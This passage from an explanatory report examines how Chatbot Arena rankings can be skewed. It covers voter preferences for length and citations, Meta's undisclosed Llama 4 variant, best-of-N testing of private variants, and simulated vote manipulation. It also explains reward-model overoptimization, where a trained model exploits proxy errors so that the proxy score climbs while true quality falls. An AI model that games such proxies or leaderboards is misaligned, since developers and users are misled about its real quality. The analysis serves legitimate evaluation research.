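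Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. If these are also changes per standard deviation, an increase of one standard deviation in either kind would raise the chance of winning an even match to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the answer's claim had no significant effect, so there is no sign that voters penalized them.

This is better evidence of appeal than the length coefficient, because a citation that doesn't support its claim adds little or nothing to the answer. But some of the "irrelevant" pages were on neighbouring topics, and a reader might have found them useful anyway. Thorough answers also make more claims and so tend to have more citations of both kinds, which could raise both coefficients. Miroyan and colleagues also say that these are correlations. Still, the gap would probably be larger than 0.02 if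 voters were opening the links.

Voters on Search Arena liked long answers even more than voters on the main site did, with a length coefficient of 0.334. The coefficient was only 0.156 for simple factual questions, so the preference for length depends on the question. Voters also marked answers down slightly for citing Wikipedia. This seems sensible, because when the researchers read some of the rejected answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events.

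### Researchers as raters

People who know a subject might be harder to impress. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Their first raters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training, and the site has collected more than 20,000 votes. Both models in a battle receive the same 30 extracts from papers and write an answer with citations. The models are told to avoid bold text and bullet points, and another model removes any that remain.

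These raters did tell good citations from bad ones, as the table shows. The figures for the other two sites are the ones Zhao and colleagues use for comparison.

| Coefficient | Chatbot Arena | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

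The researchers were also consistent. A second expert from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time, and raters who saw the same pair again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time. Three of the paper's authors reviewed later votes from the wider scientific community and judged 9% wrong.

The raters' expertise may explain why SciArena's results differ from Search Arena's, but three other differences could each explain part of the gap: SciArena's answers have no formatting, its models all work from the same sources, and people who ask that kind of question normally check sources as part of their job. A fair comparison would have ordinary users and researchers rate the same answers.

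Later work on the same votes makes the picture less tidy. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons with a regression that also allowed for how much unique content each answer had, and for differences between models, subjects and types of question. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured by entropy:

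diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Ten citations of ten different papers have a diversity of 3.3, and ten citations of one paper have a diversity of zero. Hou and colleagues found that one standard deviation more diversity than the competing answer raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while one standard deviation more citations lowered it by 3.5. They found no reliable preference for longer answers. Zhao and colleagues had found a slight preference for more citations and a positive coefficient for length.

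Whether raters appear to like long answers with many citations can depend on which variables the regression controls for, even when the votes come from the same site. This is a reason to be cautious about any style-controlled score, including Arena's.

Hou and colleagues found that experts also favoured longer answers. They analysed a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons by 31 raters who had or were studying for PhDs. An advantage of one standard deviation in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points, more than any other feature. The chance fell by about 10 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the citations in an answer's text and its list of references. None of the four language models acting as automatic judges reacted as strongly to such mismatches.

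### One ranking for everybody

A single ranking assumes that people want roughly the same things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena's first year. It ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each user's ranking with the one from everybody's votes. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, so a typical user's ranking had almost nothing in common with the overall one. With Elo ratings, the average correlation was 0.43.

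Twenty-five votes are too few to show that most users have quite different tastes. Each vote involves two models, so a user with 25 votes has seen each of 20 models two or three times. If everyone had the same tastes and the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 100 points, then by a rough calculation, a ranking from one user's 25 votes would correlate only about 0.4 with the true ranking, and one from 60 votes a little under 0.6. The Elo figure of 0.43 is within that range.

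The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 is also suspicious, since both methods used the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo averages away. A simpler explanation is that Bradley-Terry estimates become unstable with so little data. If a model has won both of its two battles, for example, its estimated strength has no upper limit. Elo starts all models at the same rating and moves them in small steps, so a few lucky wins don't count for too much.

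The evidence is firmer that the best model depends on the task. Jung and colleagues compared models with at least 4,000 votes each and found that the models' ranking changed from topic to topic. Someone who wants help with poetry has little use for a ranking in which nearly a third of the prompts concern software. Arena has responded by publishing more rankings. In November 2025 it added eight for different occupations and one for expert-level prompts, which make up only 5.5% of the prompts it receives.

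### The argument over measuring preference

The case for Arena's approach begins with the fact that only 19% of the prompts on Search Arena were simple factual lookups. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or a piece of writing, which seldom have an answer key. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted, and on Arena that person is also the judge. The researchers claim only that the winning answer suited the user better, not that it is correct. Li and colleagues consider style a legitimate part of this judgment, because people care about how a model says something as well as what it says.

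Arena also publishes its ranking code, some of its votes and a record of changes to its method, which allowed Jung and colleagues and Gârbacea and colleagues to study it.

The harshest criticism comes from Surge AI, which sells a competing kind of evaluation and so benefits if developers lose faith in Arena. It argues that visitors skim for two seconds and reward length, bold headings and emoji. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer wrongly claimed that a 9-inch round cake tin is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.

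The example is real, but 52% seems too high as a general rate of disagreement. If ties are left out, two people voting by coin toss would disagree only 50% of the time. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of Search Arena's battles, and the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time when ties were excluded. Chiang and colleagues also found that public votes agreed well with those of experts. Surge AI's figure could depend heavily on how it chose its votes and treated ties.

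Some details of the criticism are also inaccurate. Chen and colleagues found that emoji had no effect of their own. Arena does have filters, contrary to Surge AI's complaint that it has no quality control, but Surge AI is right that none of them removes a voter who reads carelessly and believes whatever sounds confident. Arena's own researchers agree with the criticism about length and published the numbers first. The remaining dispute is whether a regression can correct for votes that people cast without checking the answers. It can correct for length, at least roughly, but not for a confident falsehood about cake tins, because none of its variables measures whether an answer is wrong.

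### Seventh on Arena, first on a benchmark index

In November 2026 Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, gave people another reason to ask what Arena measures. It entered Arena's text ranking in seventh place, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家. But Artificial Analysis, a company that runs AI models through benchmark tasks, puts it first of 74 models on its Intelligence Index in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

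The top of Arena's text ranking for 16–22 November looked like this:

| Place | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ± 10 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ± 5 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513 ± 9 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ± 6 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1506 ± 6 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 9 |
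| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 5 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 |

Fable 5.2's rank of seventh exaggerates its distance from the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. The gap is 24 points, so Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 53% of their battles. Given the margins of error, Fable 5.2 is clearly behind only the first two models, and the order of the other eight is uncertain.

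Fable 5.2 has the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the ranking in February, so nine months of work at Anthropic made no visible difference on the text ranking. Benchmarks did show progress over part of that time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 four points above Fable 5 on its index, while on Arena Fable 5.1 is one point below Fable 5.

Arena's voters put Fable 5.2 first in the web development ranking, where they judge websites that the models have built. It has 1824 points, though Claude Opus 5.5 is only 5 points behind and the two are effectively tied. This seems to count against one possible explanation, that voters can't recognise a better answer or don't reward it. Part of the reason for the result may be that a broken website is easier to notice than a false sentence.

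Fable 5.2 also leads Arena's ranking of agents, meaning models that carry out longer tasks using software tools. This ranking, introduced in June 2026, relies less on votes and more on what users did during the work, such as whether they downloaded the files a model made, complained or asked it to try again. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which draws on more than a million such sessions, Fable 5.2 leads by 107 points.

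Until September 2026, one of these signals, the steerability score, measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

So the disagreement is mostly between results on short text conversations and results on harder work. In an AI newsletter review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. If most people on Arena ask everyday questions, most of its leading models will answer them well, and votes will depend on small differences in manner. The text ranking would then be accurate for everyday questions but a poor guide to anything harder.

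The two kinds of measure sometimes agree. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported that Fable 5 led both Artificial Analysis's new industry indices and Arena's three main rankings.

The gap in November therefore doesn't prove that Google's models won by being more pleasing, or that voters made mistakes. A benchmark index isn't a neutral measure of quality either, because someone chooses its tasks, and perhaps few Arena visitors need those tasks done. To find out whether appeal decided the result, someone would have to check which answers were correct in the battles that Fable 5.2 lost.

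## Private model variants on Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 entry

Style control adjusts scores after people have voted, so it doesn't affect which version of a model a company enters. In April 2025, Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena and released a different one to the public. Soon afterwards, researchers reported that Meta had been testing dozens of versions on the site's voters. LMArena, which ran the site, defended the practice.

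### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April in two sizes, Scout and Maverick. Its announcement gave Maverick a Chatbot Arena score of 1417. The score put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. Huang and Palazzolo reported in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that the score also made a version of Maverick the site's best open-source model.

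The version of Maverick that developers downloaded was different from the one on Chatbot Arena. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* reports that several researchers noticed Meta's disclosure that the Arena model was an "experimental chat version", which it had "optimized for conversationality". With style control, this version dropped from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

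On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version of Maverick to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

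Models on the site are often only a few points apart, so a gap of 30 places is smaller than it may sound. If the average gap between neighboring models was about four points, as it was further down the ranking that spring, 30 places would be roughly 120 points, and the chat version would beat the public one in about two battles out of three. The Decoder also points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used model, ranked below the older Qwen 2.5, so a low place did not prove that a model was bad.

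The public version had mixed results on quality measures. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its index, later 50, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3 at 53. On a test by the website Fiction.live of how well models understand long stories, it scored 28.1% with 120,000 tokens of text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Neither result shows how the tuning for conversation affected quality, because neither organisation compared the two versions.

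The untuned version ranked 30 places below the chat version. Style control, which corrects for length and formatting, lowered the chat version by three places, so those two features probably explain only a small part of the difference. Tone may explain some of the rest, since the model fell when Chen and colleagues corrected for tone and emoji as well. The chat version may also have been better at conversation.

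### What Meta's staff said

Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality users reported on services that hadn't finished setting up the new models. That may have been true, but it didn't explain why Meta had entered a different model on Chatbot Arena.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that Willison excerpted on 1 May that it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He was explaining away a poor ranking, so he had a reason to make the test sound easy to game, but Meta had in fact done what he described. He added that Meta would be guided mainly by what users of its products say they want and by their "revealed preferences", both of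 which also measure users' reactions.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him from the interview as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

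LeCun was not a close witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that, by his own account, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His statement is also compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because using different models for different tests isn't the same as training on the test questions.

### Counting the hidden variants

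Meta had other unreleased models on the site besides the chat version. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues ran a script that visited Chatbot Arena about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. It asked each pair of anonymous models who they were and recorded the labels the site revealed after the vote. LMArena discards such conversations, so the visits shouldn't have affected the ranking.

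In 5,864 battles, Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the separate ranking for models that read images. The private models had code names such as "goose", "jerky" and "deep-inertia", and none came from an academic laboratory. In the abstract of the paper's NeurIPS version, Singh and colleagues describe an unnamed provider that tested 27 variants before making public one model, which ranked second.

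Asking a model who made it is a rough method. For example, some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. A few of the attributions could be wrong, but LMArena's published reply didn't dispute the count for Meta.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Chatbot Arena. They began looking into the site in November 2024 because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. Both the researchers and LMArena therefore had a stake in the findings.

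"The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests that companies may have been testing private variants before the period its data cover. On 14 November 2024 an experimental Gemini model took first place, on 20 November a new version of ChatGPT replaced it, and on 21 November another Gemini model retook the lead. A company can hardly develop two leading models in a week, but it can test several at once and release them one after the other. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google might have had a second model nearly ready.

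### Why the best of several scores is too high

LMArena published results only for models that were publicly available. A company could therefore test many variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues call this a best-of-N strategy and prove that it raises the expected score. If s₁ to s_N are the scores of N variants, each an independent draw from the same distribution, then

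E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁] for N ≥ 2

where E means the average over many repetitions. The proof is short. Let F(x) be the probability that one score is no higher than x. The probability that all N scores are no higher than x is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. High values are therefore more likely for the maximum than for a single score. The average gain is the area between the two curves:

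gain = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

It is zero only if every score is bound to be the same.

The inequality doesn't give the size of the gain, and the preprint is inconsistent about it. Its main text reports that in a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the same section still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Neither the NeurIPS abstract nor the slides Singh and colleagues presented there include a figure. The 50-point figure is the better one to use because the appendix describing the simulation repeats it.

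That appendix also separates two sources of gain. One is luck. For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of the error in its score is

σ = 347 / √n

With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation is 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues multiply it by √(2 ln N), a standard approximation for the highest of N draws, and get 17.7 points for 50 identical variants. The approximation is too high when N is this small. The exact average for the highest of 50 normal draws is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or 14 points.

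The other source of the gain is real differences in how much voters like the variants. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix's estimate of the gain from 50 variants is about 56 points, while the exact average is 47. The result depends far more on the 20-point assumption than on anything else in the calculation, and the researchers had no data on how much Meta's or Google's variants differed.

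A company that tests many variants can finish ahead of a rival whose models are better on average. On the same assumptions, the best of 20 variants should score about 39 points above the company's average. The company would then usually beat a rival that entered only one model, even if its own typical model were 30 points worse than the rival's.

### Two live tests

To see what happens on the real site, Cohere entered pairs of its own models in March 2025 without telling LMArena how they were related. The first pair, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. With margins of error around 20 points, two identical models will end up at least 17 points apart by chance about a quarter of the time.

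The second pair were two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been strong candidates for release, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. If voters liked the two equally, a gap this wide would arise only about 3% of the time, so some of it is probably a real difference in preference. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extremes of those the models obtained, which suggests that the 38-point gap is on the high side.

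The table converts these gaps into the chance that the higher-scoring model wins a battle between the two.

| Gap | Points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Luck among 50 variants, LMArena's estimate | 11 | 51.6% |
| Two identical copies on the live site | 17 | 52.4% |
| Luck among 50 variants, Singh and colleagues' estimate | 17.7 | 52.5% |
| Two different variants on the live site | 38 | 55.4% |
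| Best of 20 variants, simulated | 50 | 57.1% |
| Best of 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points | 56 | 58.0% |
| Best of 10 variants, from the summary box | 100 | 64.0% |

A visitor would hardly notice most of these differences, but a company might, because a difference of 38 points meant a difference of ten places in that part of the ranking.

### Who gets the battles

Every battle also gives the companies involved a prompt from a real user, so private variants bring in data as well as scores. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (anyone can download their weights, though not always under a fully open licence) together received 29.7%. Companies can use this data to train models that do better with Chatbot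 Arena's voters.

The site also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in 34% of the battles that the researchers sampled, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. These figures overstate the usual rates, because each is the highest of many daily readings, and each reading is based on only 100 to 200 battles. The researchers criticise Meta's score for the same flaw, but it can't explain a tenfold difference in how often the models appeared.

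Other models had almost stopped appearing. In the spring of 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. That included 80% of companies' closed models and nearly 90% of open ones.

Retiring models can distort a ranking because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The Bradley-Terry fit treats a 2023 win as if it had happened under today's conditions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues retired one model just as the second kind of task was becoming common, and the order of the models changed. Because they chose the win rates themselves, the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how much it affected the real ranking.

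### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed the paper within days. Its main objection, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, was to the simulated gain of 100 points. LMArena correctly said that the original graph came from drawing random numbers around an average of 1200 with an arbitrary variance, and that the size of the gain depended entirely on the variance chosen. The revised preprint simulates battles and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them, but how much the variants differ is still an assumption.

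LMArena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that even this gain disappears as new users vote on the released model.

LMArena objected that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies in the live tests overlapped, and that the researchers had left the intervals out. The revised preprint includes them. The objection is sound for the identical copies but weaker for the two different variants. The variants' intervals also overlap slightly, but the difference between two scores can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap.

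LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine variants for Cohere since the start of 2025, which it said was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That comparison omits Meta and Google, which had the most variants. A policy open to everyone can still favour companies with many variants to test, and Singh and colleagues believe some developers didn't know they could test more than one.

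LMArena also objected to the figure of 8.8% for the share of data that open models had received, and put the share at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models in the revised preprint brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Finally, LMArena defended the practice itself. It argued that a benchmark should help people find the best model, and that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. The Decoder quotes it as saying that if testing helps models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

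### Luck and appeal

LMArena is largely right about how much a lab can gain by luck from testing several variants, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. LMArena estimates the gain at 11 points, while its critics' formula gives 14 to 18. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that takes LMArena's side, also says that the gain grows very slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as battles accumulate.

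New votes dilute the luck gradually. If votes from before the release still count toward the score, a winner with 14 lucky points from 3,000 votes keeps 7 of them after 3,000 new votes and 1.4 after 27,000. Popular new models collect votes quickly, so the error is small within weeks. It is largest on release day, when companies announce their scores.

Luck can't explain the Llama 4 case. If Meta's 27 variants had been identical and received 3,000 votes each, the luckiest would have gained about 13 points, far less than the gap between second place and 32nd. The chat version scored well because voters liked its answers, and new voters would probably have liked them too.

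LMArena doesn't answer this part of the complaint. *Feedback on Figure 7* says that real differences between variants are "not a problem", because picking the best model is part of a benchmark's job. But a variant's true score on Chatbot Arena reflects how often voters prefer it, which depends on both its quality and its appeal. In the example with 50 variants and a spread of 20 points, the winner leads by 47 points on average. About 4 of those points are luck, which further votes will remove. The other 43 reflect a lasting preference among voters, whether for quality or for appeal.

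Singh and colleagues also blur this distinction, but in the opposite direction, by calling the whole gain a bias that persists even with unlimited votes. If one variant really wins more battles than the others, its higher score accurately measures what voters prefer. But it may be misleading to treat that score as a measure of general ability, or to compare it with the score of a company that had only one try.

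LMArena's defence works best if the purpose is to find the model people like most and people then get that model. Meta's score and second-place rank did not apply to the version of Maverick that developers could download. LMArena itself objected to this in April, so its later praise for suiting people's preferences makes sense only if it was objecting to the lack of disclosure, not the tuning.

The critics wanted LMArena to publish the score of every variant and to limit each company to a small number at a time, such as three. With a spread of 20 points, a limit of three would cut the expected gain from 42 points (for 27 variants) to 18. Publishing all the scores would let readers see how much the variants differed and take into account how many were tested. But neither rule would stop a company from entering a single model trained to please voters, and by Zuckerberg's account training one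 was easy.

### Testing rules and revenue since 2025

LMArena accepted some of the criticism. It promised to mark retired models clearly and to say publicly that every developer may test several variants. For developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, it also planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had 2,000 new votes. These plans are still on LMArena's website.

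The threshold of ten leaves some room for luck. The best of ten identical variants with 2,000 votes each would gain about 12 points by chance and carry no label. The label comes off after a certain number of votes, so it can warn readers about scores raised by luck but not about scores raised by appeal to raters.

Arena's current rules still allow private testing, but they limit how many votes it can take up by reserving a share of battles for pairs of public models.

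In September 2025, Arena began selling detailed analyses of how its users judge a model, both to AI developers and to other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the rate in December 2025. Customers pay for what they use, so the revenue isn't guaranteed to recur.

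Arena now earns money from companies it ranks, and it earns more when they test more. This doesn't mean that paying customers get better scores, but a strict limit on the number of variants could now reduce Arena's revenue. In 2025, such a limit would mainly have inconvenienced a few large developers.

### Deliberate manipulation

Companies that test many variants still depend on honest votes. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues used a public set of more than 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 55 models to simulate several ways of manipulating a ranking. Single methods raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination raised one by as many as 45. Nearly every model they tested could rise at least somewhat.

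The weakness comes from combining the Bradley-Terry model with open participation, so it affects any such ranking that lets outsiders vote, choose the prompts or add models. It remains even when the organisers are honest, though Fleisig and colleagues propose defences against each method of manipulation. A vote for a charming answer at least shows that the answer pleased somebody, whereas a manipulated ranking may measure neither quality nor appeal.

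The results come from stored votes, so they don't show that anyone has manipulated the live ranking. Arena filters out suspicious voting patterns, and a ranking with more votes is harder to move. The simulations don't establish how well those filters would work against someone who knew about them.

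## Reward models and automatic judges trained on human votes

A vote on Chatbot Arena affects a ranking and can later become training data, because Arena publishes some of its votes and companies can keep the prompts and results from their own models' battles. A developer can fit a reward model to such votes, train a new model to score well on it, and enter that model on the site, where the same kind of visitor votes on it. Automatic judges make this cycle faster. A test that uses one costs $10 to $20 per model, so a developer can run it repeatedly before any visitor sees the model.

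The new model therefore trains on nearly the same measure it is later tested on. It can learn whatever appeals to voters, and it can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes in predicting their votes.

### A gold model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how much damage those mistakes do, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which are now very old. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights), which chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained much smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score. Because the experiment treats the gold score as the truth, any gap between the two scores is the proxy's error.

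They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which says how far the new model's answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(P_new / P_start), where the two P's are the probabilities that each model gives to the answer. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting model's average:

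Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the score improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the damage builds up. Setting the slope to zero shows that the score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the whole gain is lost by twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is lost by about 2.7 times that distance.

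The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The proxy's own score roughly follows a similar curve with a much smaller β, set here to 0.05.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 2.19 | 0.94 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 0.75 |

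As the number of answers increases from 150 to 1,400, the proxy score rises from 1.80 to 2.19 while the gold score falls from 1.00 to 0.94. A developer who sees only the proxy score would think the answers were still improving.

Gao and colleagues report results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest of 10 answers, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. The proxy's top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for a single question are noisy, and the gold score later recovered. The proxy's top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, which the gold model also wrongly scored above the sponge, at 0.55.

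The curves were much smoother when averaged over many questions. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls because optimised answers become unlike the ones the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error can't explain the fall, because independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the gold score's rise, as in the earlier example with 20 variants.

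### Later measurements

Some newer training methods, such as direct preference optimisation, don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts a language model so that the answers people chose become more likely than the ones they rejected. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, so overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. The paper used win rates from an automatic judge, GPT-4, in place of the gold score.

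Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that the best possible gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of K and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't help and may do harm.

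Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 1,000 prompts from a public set of Arena data and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%. A formula with log M fitted almost as well, but formulas with M or √M did not fit. They have not yet tested the result with human raters or by training a language model.

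Evidence from ordinary training runs is less formal. In lecture slides for a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline.

### A training experiment with Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested how much a company could gain from Chatbot Arena's data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of the training examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

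They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that an automatic judge scores. Li, Chiang and colleagues selected the prompts from 200,000 that visitors had typed on Chatbot Arena (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). A language model rated each prompt for qualities such as specificity and the need for technical accuracy, and two prompts from each of 250 topics went into the test. In the training experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the judge, comparing each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table also includes scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

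| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is equivalent to a gain of about 204 Elo points. Three quarters of that gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the improvement.

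Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain is specific to Arena. MMLU is weak evidence for that, because it tests knowledge, and learning to write better replies seldom adds much knowledge. The model may have improved at open-ended questions from any source. If the Arena examples included answers from stronger models, it may also have learned from good answers. A fairer comparison would have used the same judge to score replies to prompts from a different chatbot's users.

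Repeated prompts give companies with recent Arena data a further advantage. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or about 9% including near-copies.

LMArena objected that the experiment showed nothing about Chatbot Arena, since ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an automatic judge and no human votes. That description of ArenaHard is correct, and its prompts were also selected to be hard and technical, while many people on Chatbot Arena just say hello. But the site's own team had promoted ArenaHard as a fast way to predict Chatbot Arena's rankings. In their abstract, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 98.6% with those rankings. Their comparison of 20 leading models gives a rank correlation of 93.2% and an agreement score of 90.9%. The agreement score adds one point for each pair of models that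 both tests rank in the same order with confidence, subtracts one for each pair they rank in opposite orders with confidence, and averages over all pairs.

These figures come from models that nobody had trained for the comparison, so they can't settle how people would have voted on Cohere's three.

### High correlations and small differences

An automatic judge's scores can closely match voters' ratings across a leaderboard and still be a poor guide to one company's variants of a model. Suppose voters' ratings of the models on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 100 points, and the judge's score is the voters' rating plus an unrelated bonus for length with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between the judge's scores and the voters' ratings is then 0.98. If a developer uses the same judge to choose among variants of one model, and voters' ratings of those variants have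 a standard deviation of only 10 points while the length bonus varies as much as before, the correlation falls to 0.45.

Weak and strong models differ so much in quality that the difference hides a judge's bias toward longer answers. When a developer uses the same judge to tune a single model, the variants are closer in quality, so the bias is no longer hidden. Training also increases whatever the judge rewards, so the variants' answers may come to differ more in length than ordinary models' answers do.

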